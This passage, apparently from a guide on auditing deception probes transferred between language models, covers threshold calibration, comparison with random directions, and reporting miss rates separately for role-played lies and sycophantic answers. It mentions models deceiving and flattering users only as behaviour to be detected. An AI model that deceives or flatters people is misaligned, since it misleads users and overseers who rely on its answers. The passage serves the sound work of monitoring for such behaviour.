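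2. **Validate on labelled safety cases in the second model.** The labels should describe what that model did, because a prompt that asks for deception doesn't always produce it. For a detector, auditors should first reset the threshold on harmless prompts and then measure the share of harmful cases it catches on separate data. For an intervention, they should compare its effect with that of random directions and check for damage to ordinary use.
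3. **Report failures by type of input.** If a detector catches 99% of 900 role-played lies but only 20% of 100 sycophantic ones, its overall rate is still 91%.

Auditors with enough labelled cases could instead train a new probe in the second model. Transfer is most useful when labelled cases are scarce, because a transferred probe needs none for training, so all of them can be used for testing. Even then, a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. If the probe catches all 50 cases of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.
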